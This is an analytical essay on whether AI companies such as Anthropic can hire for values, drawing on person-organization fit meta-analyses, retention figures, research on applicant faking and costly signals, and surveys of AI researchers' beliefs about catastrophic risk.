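Cable and Judge (1995), in *The Role of Person-Organization Fit in Organizational Selection Decisions*, studied something close to a culture interview. The interviewers came from 35 organizations hiring students at a large American university. After an interview, the interviewer rated how well the applicant fit the organization and sorted 40 values by how well they described the applicant. The applicants later sorted the same values to describe themselves, and about six months after the interviews, the interviewers sorted them to describe their organizations.

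Cable and Judge had two measures of the match in values for 110 interviews. One compared the organization's values with the applicant's values as the recruiter perceived them, and the other compared them with the values the applicant reported. Recruiters' ratings of fit had a correlation of 0.67 with the match they perceived. The correlation with the match based on applicants' own reports was only 0.15 in the paper's results table and 0.22 in its text.

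The ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the recruiters' recommendations, 0.52 with job offers, and 0.52 with how much the recruiter liked the applicant. Some of these figures are probably too high, because Cable and Judge asked each recruiter to report on at least one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, which leaves out many ordinary cases in between. Recruiters also weren't necessarily the ones who got the values wrong, since a student who describes himself as careful may be mistaken or may be saying what he would like to be true.

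Kristof-Brown and colleagues also found this pattern when they pooled several studies of hiring. Perceived fit correlated with job offers at 0.50, and calculated fit at 0.03. So employers hire people who seem to fit, but those people may not be much more likely than other applicants to share the organization's values.

### Performance, turnover and attitudes

*The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (Arthur, Bell and colleagues, 2006) examined whether employers should hire on fit, using a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to the larger ones. It estimated a validity coefficient of 0.15 for job performance (36 samples, 5,377 people), 0.24 for turnover (8 samples, 2,476 people) and 0.31 for attitudes such as job satisfaction (109 samples, 108,328 people). For turnover, a positive number means that people who fit were more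 likely to stay.

All three numbers are corrected for random error in the questionnaires and ratings. Before the correction they were 0.12, 0.21 and 0.25. An employer has to use imperfect measures, so these lower numbers are closer to what it would get.

A validity of 0.15 is small but has some value. Suppose that fit and job performance both follow a bell curve and that half of all applicants would be good hires. An employer that hired the half who fit best would get about 55 good hires out of 100 instead of 50. The validity for a job's core tasks was 0.10, about the same as for years of education and well below the usual figures for structured interviews. The results also varied so much between samples that Arthur and colleagues couldn't rule out workplaces where fit makes no difference to performance or goes with slightly worse work. The same was true of turnover.

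The meta-analysis by Kristof-Brown and colleagues covers 172 studies of several kinds of fit, including fit with a job or a supervisor. The table shows their results for fit with an organization next to those of Arthur and colleagues. A positive value for turnover again means that people with better fit were more likely to stay.

| Outcome | Arthur and colleagues | Kristof-Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
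| Overall performance | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Core tasks | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Helping others and making extra effort | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Staying with the employer | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Commitment to the organization | 0.31 | 0.51 |

In both columns, fit predicts how people feel about their employer much better than it predicts how well they do their core tasks. An earlier meta-analysis of 21 studies by Verquer, Beehr and Wagner (2003) looked only at attitudes. Arthur and colleagues report that their results for attitudes were generally similar.

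Hoffman and Woehr (2006), in *A quantitative review of the relationship between person–organization fit and behavioral outcomes*, reached a slightly more favorable conclusion: fit was weakly to moderately related to performance, to helpful behavior beyond the job description, and to turnover. *Incremental Validity of Person-Organization Fit Over the Big Five Personality Measures* (Tsai, Chen and Chen, 2012) cites a figure of 0.28 from Hoffman and Woehr for core tasks, more than twice what the other meta-analyses found. That figure may apply only to objective (calculated) fit, since the figures Tsai and colleagues quote from the other meta-analyses are mostly of that kind. Even so, it would still disagree with Arthur and colleagues, who put the correlation between objective fit and performance at 0.12.

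People who fit an organization seem to work better and stay longer partly because they like being there. When Arthur and colleagues controlled for job satisfaction, commitment and plans to quit, the link between fit and performance fell from 0.15 to 0.06, and the link with turnover fell from 0.24 to 0.12. An employer could therefore get some of the same benefit by treating its staff well, whatever their values.

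Kristof-Brown and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between fit with the job and overall performance, nearly three times the figure for fit with the organization. Fit with the job means that the person's abilities suit the work or that the work gives the person what they want. A company that turns down an engineer who loves debugging and hires one who shares its mission but finds debugging tedious may be choosing the kind of fit that predicts performance less well.

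### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because the same person often supplies all the information. If an employee rates both her fit and her helpfulness, a good mood or a high opinion of herself will raise both ratings and create a correlation between them. Kristof-Brown and colleagues checked for this by grouping studies according to who did the rating.

| Source of the ratings | Core tasks | Helping others and making extra effort |
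|---|---|---|
| One person rated everything | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| One person supplied some of the ratings | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| A different person supplied each rating | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The right-hand column is relevant to the case for requiring commitment. Advocates want researchers who will run tedious extra tests when nobody is checking. Extra effort is the closest thing the fit studies measured, although supervisors can only rate the effort they see. Its correlation with fit was 0.27 across all the studies, but only 0.06 when different people rated fit and effort. The lower figure comes from just three samples, with 629 people in all, so the true correlation could easily be higher. The pattern for overall performance was less tidy, with correlations of 0.22, −0.02 and 0.18.

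Turnover is less susceptible to this problem because whether someone left is a matter of record, but few studies have examined it. Arthur and colleagues had only eight samples, totaling 2,476 people. One sample supplied 914 of those people and had a correlation of just 0.06. That study measured fit by subtracting one set of ratings from another. Across four smaller samples where fit was measured by correlating the two sets instead, the estimate was 0.45. Arthur and colleagues also found an estimate of 0.38 for studies that measured only shared values, though these included just 942 people in total.

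The kind of match also matters for job satisfaction. In the data that Kristof-Brown and colleagues collected, job satisfaction correlated 0.51 with shared values, 0.31 with shared goals, and 0.08 with a personality that suited the organization. The personality figure comes from only five small samples. If it is roughly right, an interviewer who passes people because they seem like good company is selecting for something only weakly related even to how satisfied they will be in the job. That favors interviews that ask about specific values, as Daniela Amodei recommends, over ones that rely on general impressions.

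Two of the individual studies are closer to hiring than most. In a study of call centers by McCulloch and Turban (2007), which Tsai and colleagues describe, a measure of fit improved on a test of mental ability in predicting who would stay, but not who would do well. Tsai and colleagues studied high-tech professionals in Taiwan, whose work is more like that of AI engineers. Employees who fit were more helpful to their colleagues and more committed to the company and their supervisors. For some of these results, fit added information beyond a standard personality test. But these employees already had their jobs when they were tested.

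All the large meta-analyses are about twenty years old. *Person-organization fit theory and research* (Kristof-Brown, Schneider and Su, 2023), a more recent review, still treats the best way to measure fit as unresolved and describes strengths and weaknesses in every method.

### From employees to applicants

The research on job performance has a larger gap for hiring, because in all 36 performance samples that Arthur and colleagues found, researchers measured the fit of existing employees. Employers have to judge fit before hiring, and there are several reasons to expect worse results when they do.

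Fit can grow after a person joins. QIC-WD reports that new employees feel they fit better when they have a mentor and when colleagues affirm who they are. Someone who is praised and promoted in her first year may also come to feel that she belongs. A researcher who surveys her in her second year will find both high fit and good work, but the fit may be a result of the good work rather than a cause. A culture interview before she was hired could not have detected fit that developed later.

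Employees filling in a confidential survey also have little reason to lie, whereas applicants want the job. And an interviewer has to infer values that employees report directly in the survey. For a rough calculation, suppose that an interviewer's impression is useful only to the extent that it reflects a real match in values. In Cable and Judge's study, the match that recruiters saw had a correlation of 0.22 with the match based on the applicants' own accounts. Arthur and colleagues estimated that objective fit had a correlation of 0.12 with performance and 0.23 with retention. Multiplying each of these by 0.22 suggests that an interviewer's impression would have a correlation of about 0.03 with performance and 0.05 with retention.

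These numbers are probably too pessimistic. An interviewer may notice other useful traits, such as conscientiousness, and applicants' descriptions of themselves are an imperfect standard. A trained interviewer who asks about past conduct may also do better than a campus recruiter. But the calculation shows why an employer can't expect an hour's conversation to match the 0.15 or 0.24 found by surveying employees.

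The published figures may also be too low, because people who dislike an organization's values often don't apply, don't get hired or soon leave. Those who remain differ less in fit than the applicants did, which weakens the measured correlation. If fit varied 50% more among applicants than among employees, a correlation of 0.15 among employees would correspond to about 0.22 among applicants. Arthur and colleagues accept that their estimate for performance may be too low for this reason, but they doubt that the effect is large. In studies that measured attitudes some time after fit, the correlation between the two was 0.44 for employees and 0.37 for applicants, although a narrower range of fit among employees should have made their correlation the lower one.

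They advise employers to be cautious about hiring on fit without first checking that it works in their own organization. They suggest fit may be more useful after hiring, for example in deciding where to place people.

### Caring more than the employer does

A single fit score doesn't show whether an employee cares about safety more or less than her company does. Kristof-Brown and colleagues reviewed studies that kept the person's and the organization's ratings separate. People's attitudes were much worse when they wanted more of something than the organization offered, but hardly suffered when it offered more than they wanted. People were also happier when they and the organization both valued something highly than when neither did.

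If this applies to AI safety, an engineer who cares little about catastrophe could be content at a company that cares a great deal, while one who cares more than the company does would be miserable. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in protest, looks like an example of the second. A culture interview that selects for deep concern about safety would improve retention only as long as the company acted on that concern. The most committed employees might be the first to leave after a decision such as Anthropic's to drop its pledge on pausing training.

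That may be what a safety advocate wants, since the risk of losing its best people gives a company a reason to keep its promises. But it means that turnover at a company with a mission could be low either because the staff are committed and satisfied with how the company behaves or because they don't care enough to object.

### Start-ups that hired for fit

Fit might help a company as a whole even if it does little for each employee's performance. People who agree on what matters may need fewer rules and spend less time on disputes, and ratings of individual employees would not show these benefits.

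The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies is the best-known study of this question. Starting in the mid-1990s, James Baron, Michael Hannan and their colleagues followed nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. They asked founders how they had originally imagined keeping employees, coordinating their work and choosing whom to hire. Some founders wanted people with the skills for an immediate task, some wanted exceptional talent, and some wanted people who would fit the culture.

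The answers tended to come in a few combinations. In the "commitment" model, the company hired for cultural fit, kept people through a sense of belonging, and relied on colleagues to keep each other in line. In the "star" model, it hired the most talented people it could find, kept them with interesting work, and gave them a lot of independence.

Companies whose founders chose the commitment model were the least likely to fail and among the quickest to go public. After going public, however, their market value grew more slowly than that of companies built on the star model. Star companies were riskier, but those that survived did very well. Changing from one model to another was disruptive and led employees to leave.

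This is the most encouraging evidence for hiring on fit, but it is hard to know how much hiring contributed to the commitment companies' success. These companies also differed in how they kept and managed people, and a founder who inspires loyalty might have succeeded with any hiring method. Only a small minority of the companies followed the model, so their record could also be due to chance. If 25 companies each had an 11 percent chance of failing, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none did. The founders also mostly wanted people who suited the company's way of working, which is very different from requiring a belief.

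Anthropic combines the two models. It asks about values in a separate interview and relies heavily on a shared sense of purpose, but it also recruits exceptional researchers and pays them accordingly. If the Stanford results carry over, the commitment model should have helped it survive its early years and go public. The same results suggest that this model could become less of an advantage from now on. But survival and market value don't measure safety, since a company could do well on both while making AI more dangerous.

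### Anthropic's retention rate

People who think Anthropic's hiring works often point to how few of its employees leave. In its 2025 report on technology workers, SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public data, put Anthropic's two-year retention rate at 80 percent, against 78 percent for Google DeepMind, 67 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

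Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is too small to mean much. If Anthropic's figure covered 200 people, it could be off by five or six points in either direction by chance alone. DeepMind's contracts may also partly explain its figure. Business Insider reported in 2025 that the company had kept some departing staff in Britain from working for competitors for up to a year.

Screening could explain most of the 13-point gap in retention between Anthropic and OpenAI or hardly any of it, depending on how well the interview works. Suppose that Anthropic would have kept 67 percent of its hires without screening, as OpenAI did, and that it hired only the half of its applicants who seemed to fit best. If its judgment of fit had a validity of 0.24, the figure that Arthur and colleagues found for turnover, it would have kept about 76 percent, which accounts for about 9 of the 13 points. With a validity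 of 0.05, as in the rough calculation for interviewers, it would have kept about 69 percent. Using the retention figure to show that the interview works would therefore be circular, because we would already need to know how well it works to tell how much of the gap comes from screening.

Many other factors could explain these retention rates. OpenAI dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023, then lost many of its safety researchers, several of them to Anthropic. Their departures lowered OpenAI's retention rate, but they might have stayed if the company had been calmer, so the lower rate is weak evidence about Anthropic's interviews. Anthropic was also a smaller company, where new employees could expect more influence and faster promotion. Meta's rate may partly reflect the large layoffs it began in late 2022, since employees laid off within two years also lower the rate.

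Rising stock may better explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both kept most of their employees than why their retention differed. Technology companies usually hand over an employee's shares in stages over about four years, so leaving early can be very expensive when the price is rising. Anthropic's valuation rose about fifteenfold between early 2023 and March 2025, but OpenAI's rose about tenfold over roughly the same period, so its employees also had a strong reason to stay.

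Company size could explain part of the imbalance in engineers changing companies, because OpenAI and DeepMind both had more employees than Anthropic. If one company has three times as many engineers as another, and engineers at both are equally likely to switch, three will move to the smaller company for every one who moves the other way. Size can't account for all of an 11 to 1 ratio. The rest shows that Anthropic was an attractive place to work, which could be because of its mission, its growth or the quality of Claude.

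Anthropic has also changed a great deal since the period SignalFire's figures cover. The people counted in the two-year retention rate must have joined by about early 2023, when Anthropic was small and most recruits came from circles that already worried about AI. By the time Anthropic listed its shares, most of its staff had worked there for less than two years.

Their choices over the next few years will be more informative. Once employees are free to sell their shares, many will never need a salary again. Some may leave to retire or start companies, including people who care about the mission but think they can serve it better elsewhere. Anthropic could compare its culture interview scores with these departures and with performance reviews. The comparison would leave out the people it rejected, but it would show whether the hires who scored highest were more likely to stay or do good work.

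## Can an interview tell conviction from rehearsed agreement?

Culture interview scores can predict who will stay or do good work only if applicants answer sincerely. An applicant who cares about AI safety and one who only wants the money can both say that they would accept a collapse in the company's stock. *Personnel selection as a signaling game* (Bangerter, Roulin and König, 2012) assumes that applicants have no incentive to be accurate about their ability or commitment unless accuracy helps them. When a job is worth more, an uncommitted applicant gains more by learning the right answers, and the interviewer learns less from hearing them.

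### What a job at Anthropic is worth

When Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, its employees held options on about 1.77 billion shares and had been promised another 1.03 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). At the initial price of $83, that comes to an average of about $43.9 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees, before tax and the cost of exercising the options. That cost averages only $2.91 a share, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026).

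Most employees have much less than the average. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million and about 600 early employees held more than $100 million. If so, the median employee held roughly $10 million.

New employees won't get the same windfall unless the share price soars again, but they also take less risk than the early staff did, because they can sell listed shares once they own them outright. According to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026), existing staff could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings.

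Some applicants pay for coaching. Successful users of one service spent an average of $4,600, according to Bloomberg. Aline Lerner, the founder of interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that a few thousand dollars is a sensible price for a salary increase of $200,000, Mills reports. Lerner sells coaching, but her reasoning holds up, because $4,600 of coaching pays for itself within a year, on average, if it raises the chance of getting a job that pays $200,000 more by 2.3 percentage points.

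The $4,600 average leaves out people who paid and failed, so it isn't evidence that coaching works. Some of the money presumably went on coding practice, but applicants can prepare for the values round too. The coaching firm IGotAnOffer has sorted the culture questions that candidates reported on Glassdoor into five types, with examples of each. Applicants who can't afford a coach can practice with Claude, as Anthropic suggests.

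### The passing-rate calculation

A more valuable job also attracts more people who don't care about the mission. Suppose an interview passes 80 percent of committed applicants and 40 percent of uncommitted ones. These rates and the applicant numbers in the table are invented. In the first column, 300 of 1,000 applicants are committed. In the second, the prospect of wealth has attracted 2,000 more uncommitted applicants, so the same 300 make up only 10 percent.

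| | 1,000 applicants | 3,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Committed applicants who pass | 240 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Uncommitted applicants who pass | 280 of 700 | 1,080 of 2,700 |
| Committed share of those who pass | 46% | 18% |
| The same share if coaching lets 60% of the uncommitted pass | 36% | 13% |

Committed applicants are twice as likely to pass, so a pass doubles the odds that an applicant is committed. Those odds rise from 3:7 to 6:7 in the first column and from 1:9 to 2:9 in the second. The interviewers are equally perceptive in both columns, but in the second, more than four out of five people who pass are uncommitted. For 46 percent of those who pass to be committed, as in the first column, the interview would have to pass only about 10 percent of uncommitted applicants instead of 40.

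A second interview with the same passing rates probably wouldn't double the odds again, because an applicant who rehearsed well enough to convince one interviewer is likely to convince the next.

### How common faking is

*Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (Levashina and Campion, 2007) defines faking as consciously distorting answers to get a better score or make a better impression. In one of its six studies, 85 students answered an anonymous questionnaire within a day of a real interview for a job or internship. About 91 percent admitted to exaggerating how well they fit the job or organization, and 95 percent admitted to adapting their opinions to the interviewer's. Three-quarters said they had invented something, and a third said they had passed off other people's experiences as their own.

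These percentages include students who faked only "to a little extent". On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a very great extent), students averaged 2.3 for exaggerating fit and 1.8 for inventing things. Students also have little work experience to draw on. An experienced engineer has more true stories to draw on but may also have more to hide.

Later research has produced similar findings. Melchers, Roulin and Buehl (2020) concluded in *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* that most applicants fake to some degree. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* cites a 2006 study by Weiss and Feldman in which 81 percent of people lied at least once in a 15-minute interview. It also reports three experiments with ways to discourage faking. None of the methods worked, and warning applicants not to fake annoyed some of them.

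Among the 85 students, insincere agreement and flattery made no measurable difference to who got a second interview or an offer, but inventing material did. Levashina and Campion estimated that inventing a little would raise a typical student's chance of one from 31 to 77 percent. With so few students, the true effect could be much smaller. If the pattern is real, an applicant gains little by pretending to agree about AI risk but may gain a lot from a made-up story about confronting a reckless boss.

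Applicants also adjust their faking to the employer. *Faking to Fit in* (Roulin and Krings, 2020) argues that applicants present whichever personality best matches the organization's culture. *The Effect of Organizational Culture on Faking in the Job Interview* (Canagasuriam and Roulin, 2021) reports an experiment in which the culture didn't change how much people faked. But it affected their idea of the ideal candidate, and through that, how they faked traits such as agreeableness and honesty. An employer that publishes its values, as Anthropic does, helps suitable people find it, but also helps everyone else imitate them.

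SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, points out that candidates who can work out what a company wants and adapt to it may be socially competent in ways that help them on the job. That skill may help a salesperson, but it is less reassuring in a safety researcher, whose job may include telling managers what they don't want to hear.

### How well interviewers detect it

Interviewers are poor at noticing faking, and experience doesn't seem to fix this. Across the five experiments in *Honest And Deceptive Impression Management In The Employment Interview*, 246 professional interviewers and 270 novices watched recorded interviews and marked the applicants' tactics as they noticed them. They often failed to identify the tactics, and they recognized honest self-promotion better than deception.

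Roulin, Bangerter and Levashina (2014) warn in *Interviewers' perceptions of impression management in employment interviews* that interviewers may wrongly believe they can see through an applicant. They compared the tactics that applicants in real interviews said they had used to make a good impression with the tactics the interviewers noticed.

An employer can't easily fix this by choosing better interviewers, either. *Individual Differences Predicting Impression Management Detection in Job Interviews* (Roulin, 2016), a study of 250 people, found that neither intelligence nor a trusting nature alone predicted how well people detected impression management. Trusting people did better if they were highly intelligent, while trusting people of low intelligence did worst.

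Rehearsal isn't evidence of insincerity. *An Investigation of Situational and Dispositional Antecedents of Faking Intentions* distinguishes faking from honest tactics, which include talking about values that the applicant and the employer share. Someone who has worried about AI for ten years wants the job badly and may practice her answers more than anyone, so an interviewer who distrusts polished answers would reject her along with the applicants who are faking.

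### Spence's theory of costly signals

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that when all applicants have reason to exaggerate, employers can look for a costly signal. This is an act that shows a trait because it would be too difficult or expensive for someone without that trait.

Spence's main example was education. Suppose an employer would pay able workers 2 and less able workers 1, but can't tell them apart. Each unit of education takes effort equivalent to 0.5 in pay for an able worker and 1 for a less able worker. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, an able worker who studies nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 she would get without studying. A less able worker would net only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he is better off not studying. The requirement separates the two groups even if the education is useless. It has to be between 1 and 2 units, because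 everyone would study if it were lower and nobody would if it were higher.

If the higher wage were 11, the signal would earn a worker an extra 10 instead of 1. Everyone would meet the old requirement, so the new one would have to be between 10 and 20 units. Similarly, a sacrifice that revealed commitment when Anthropic was small may reveal very little now.

Only discomfort with lying deters uncommitted applicants from saying they would accept worthless stock, and some people feel that discomfort more than others. Levashina and Campion found a correlation of −0.39 between how much students valued honesty and how much they faked. The stock question is therefore likely to screen out the more honest of the uncommitted applicants, and the company may hire the less honest ones.

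Declining to negotiate pay is a slightly better signal of conviction where negotiation is possible. An applicant who could have got another $30,000 gives it up by not asking. But that is a small sum next to the millions in stock that may come with the job, and an applicant with debts may need the $30,000 even if she cares deeply about the mission. Anthropic doesn't negotiate, so accepting its standard offer is no evidence of conviction.

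Past career sacrifices are more convincing than interview answers. Suppose an engineer left a $300,000 job to spend two years at a safety nonprofit for $100,000 a year. She gave up $400,000, and a reference can confirm it. If she did this in 2018, before Anthropic existed, she can hardly have done it to get Anthropic stock. If she did it in 2025, she may have been trying to improve her chances of a lucrative job at an AI company. If she expected that job to bring her $10 million, giving up $400,000 would make financial sense as long as it raised her chance of getting the job by more than 4 percentage points.

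Asking applicants what they have given up for their principles favors people with savings, so an interviewer could mistake wealth for commitment. An engineer who supports her parents, or whose visa depends on her employer, may never have been free to make such a sacrifice.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is one of the clearest costly signals in the field. He told Mills that he left two months before any of his stock would have vested. This is strong evidence that he meant his warnings, though not that they were right. But employees can send this signal only by leaving, so a company can't use it to decide whom to hire.

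### Pledges to give away stock

In 2022, at a recruiter's suggestion, Vendrov pledged to give away two-thirds of his stock. This may not be strong evidence of conviction, even though it looks much costlier than any interview answer. Someone who gave away two-thirds of today's average stake would keep about $14.6 million, which is more than most engineers could hope to earn elsewhere. If a job depended on such a pledge, the requirement would put off only a selfish applicant with a nearly comparable offer, perhaps from another AI company. And in 2022 nobody knew what the stock would be worth, so promising it away may have felt like a small sacrifice.

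Vendrov's later months at the company also show how little an employer can learn from a pledge. He writes that by November he wasn't very motivated, and by December he felt in his gut that the company wasn't doing what mattered. His managers had mostly settled the strategy he had hoped to shape. He was willing to give away most of his stock, so he evidently wanted to do good, but that didn't mean he would find the company's work worthwhile.

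A pledge is also a weaker signal if the person can take it back. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their stakes, but *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's share-listing documents describe the pledge as voluntary and revocable. By contrast, one employee who commented on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their stock to charity, the most their employer would match.

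Matching makes a binding pledge more informative. If the employer adds a dollar for every dollar given, a person who cares about the charity does twice as much good for the same sacrifice, while someone who doesn't care still loses the whole amount. Stock pledges are also fairer to applicants without savings than past sacrifices are, because the pledges come out of future wealth. A pledge is most informative when an employee makes it after getting the job, with nothing to gain from it, but by then it's too late to use in hiring.

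One participant in the same discussion gave a reason for keeping the stock: a colleague could be more persuasive inside the company if they could say that a safety decision would hurt their own stake as much as everyone else's. By this reasoning, an employee who holds $10 million in stock and argues for delaying a profitable model shows conviction by risking their own money, which someone who has already given the stock away can't do.

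### Follow-up questions about past conduct

Defenders of culture interviews can reply that nobody can rehearse every detail of their life. An applicant can prepare a story about standing up to a manager, but she may struggle if the interviewer keeps asking who else was in the room, what the manager replied, and what happened to the project afterward.

Levashina and Campion tested something close to this by giving 151 students practice interviews as part of a course. Some students answered ten questions about their past behavior, such as how they had once won over people who opposed their idea. Others answered hypothetical versions of the same questions. In about half the interviews, the interviewer added standard follow-ups such as "Why?" or "Could you please elaborate?" The students then anonymously rated how much they had faked, from 1 (not at all) to 5.

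| | No follow-up questions | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about past conduct | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| Hypothetical questions | 1.65 | 1.98 |

Students faked less when asked about their past than when asked hypothetical questions, as the defenders would expect. In Purdue University's *Purdue study may help employers uncover truth in job interviews* (2008), Levashina explains that hypothetical questions don't require an applicant to back up an answer with a specific experience. But the difference was mostly in exaggeration and ingratiation. Students invented about as much with either kind of question, and invention had correlated with success in the real interviews.

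Follow-up questions made every kind of faking more common. Students said afterward that they had taken the follow-ups as hints about which answers mattered. They faked most when hypothetical questions were combined with follow-ups. This is a problem for the question about worthless stock, which is hypothetical and comes in an interview known for its follow-ups.

The experiment doesn't prove the defenders wrong. It used generic follow-up questions, and Levashina and Campion suggest looking for other kinds that would clarify answers without prompting people to fake. They also measured how much students faked, but not whether interviewers noticed. A follow-up question could lead people to lie more and still expose them, because a longer lie gives them more chances to make a mistake.

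*Liar, Liar, Pants on Fire* (Roth, Klehe and Willhardt, 2021) found that verbal cues in deceptive answers made them less plausible, and that less plausible answers got lower ratings. An interviewer may therefore mark down an invented story without deciding that the applicant is lying. However, *Tell me sweet little lies* (Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, 2018) compared faked answers with honest ones and found that people can raise their scores by faking. So interviewers probably mark down clumsy inventions but not a well-prepared applicant's mostly true story.

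On this evidence, an employer should ask about past conduct rather than hypothetical losses, and use follow-ups to collect facts that someone else can confirm. Asking "How did that make you feel?" encourages candidates to perform. It is more useful to ask "Who did you report it to?" because the employer can then call that person, although they may be a former boss with a grudge.

An employer could also measure how easily people fool its interviewers. It could pay 30 engineers who have no interest in AI safety to prepare for a weekend and then interview among the real applicants, without telling the interviewers who they were. If 12 of them passed, the passing rate for uncommitted applicants would be about 40 percent, give or take 18 points. The rate for committed applicants would be harder to measure, because the employer would need people whose commitment it could establish without an interview.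 People who took large pay cuts to work on safety before the field paid well might be suitable.

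## How much does a belief requirement shrink the hiring pool?

An employer that requires belief in AI risk gives up whatever the doubters would have contributed. To estimate how many applicants it loses, the employer needs to know how many people could do the job, what share of them meet the requirement, and what share of those would apply.

An estimate of the hiring pool for a research job could start with people who have recently published in a leading AI conference or journal. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 of them to take a survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If 5 percent of them applied for a particular job, which is a guess, an employer with no belief requirement would get 1,000 applicants. If only 38 percent of those applicants met a belief requirement, a figure taken from the survey, 380 would remain.

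### What AI researchers believe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. For one question, respondents assumed that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. The median respondent gave the worst outcome 5 percent.

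The share of researchers who would meet a belief requirement depends heavily on the employer's threshold. The last row of the table comes from a survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), and the other rows come from AI Impacts.

| What the employer requires | Share who meet it | Out of 20,000 authors | Applicants if 5% apply |
|---|---|---|---|
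| Nothing | 100% | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| An extremely bad outcome is not impossible | At least 64% | 12,800 | 640 |
| Its chance is at least 5% | 58% | 11,600 | 580 |
| Its chance is at least 10% | 38% | 7,600 | 380 |
| Giving AI the right aims is among the field's most important problems | 13% | 2,600 | 130 |
| The chance of an extremely bad outcome is at least 25% | 10% | 2,000 | 100 |
| Existential risk is the applicant's greatest worry about AI | 3.4% | 680 | 34 |

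An employer that only requires applicants to take AI risk seriously could therefore keep more than half of the pool, while one that requires it to be their top concern would lose nearly everyone.

The last row probably exaggerates the loss. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked 4,260 researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The answers varied so much that the most common, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6 percent. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to start a pandemic might have given that answer, although she was thinking of a catastrophe. Another 4 percent named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values and under control. Even so, those two groups together make up at most 7.4 percent.

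The 10 percent threshold is also less precise than it looks. AI Impacts put three direct questions about extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power, to separate random groups. Among respondents asked how likely AI advances were to cause this, 47 percent said at least 10 percent. Among those asked how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause it, 51 percent did. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Many respondents evidently had no settled number, and an applicant without one could pass or fail depending on how the interviewer phrased the question.

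Opinions also change from year to year. In 2022, 48 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, ten points higher than in 2023, according to the journal version of the study (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). AI has since progressed much faster than these researchers expected, so the 2023 answers are a poor guide to what they think now. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not yet released the results when it published the FAQ on its methods.

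Doubters may also have been less willing to take part. Only 15 percent of the people AI Impacts invited completed the survey. Scientific American reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who already feared an existential threat. If the 10 percent answer was half as common among those who didn't reply, the true share would be about 22 percent (0.15 × 38 + 0.85 × 19). The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had an even lower response rate, 7.6 percent.

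### What counts as a catastrophe

Many more people pass if the employer leaves "catastrophe" undefined. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. The study defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual.

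Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. An applicant who considers human extinction absurd could therefore honestly say that AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The study reports averages across the panel, so it doesn't show how many of the experts would have met a 10 percent requirement.

A strict definition of belief can shrink the pool considerably. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Even among 15 specialists in existential risk, the median was 4.75 percent. An employer that required an estimate of 10 percent would have turned down most of the specialists and superforecasters.

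Agreement with a general statement is no clearer. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Since these figures add up to 120 percent, at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. They would pass an interview about whether the risk deserves attention but might fail one about whether it is large.

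Field also found that doubters knew less about the arguments. Of the experts, 63 percent had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Among experts who knew the research on supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15 percent thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

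This suggests that some doubters would qualify after learning more, but the evidence for that is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the view that people overstate the risks, and the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried read more about the subject. Field also gave each expert one of four short articles, chosen at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, but none clearly changed the experts' opinions. A reading list probably wouldn't change many applicants' minds before the interview.

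### Who would have applied anyway

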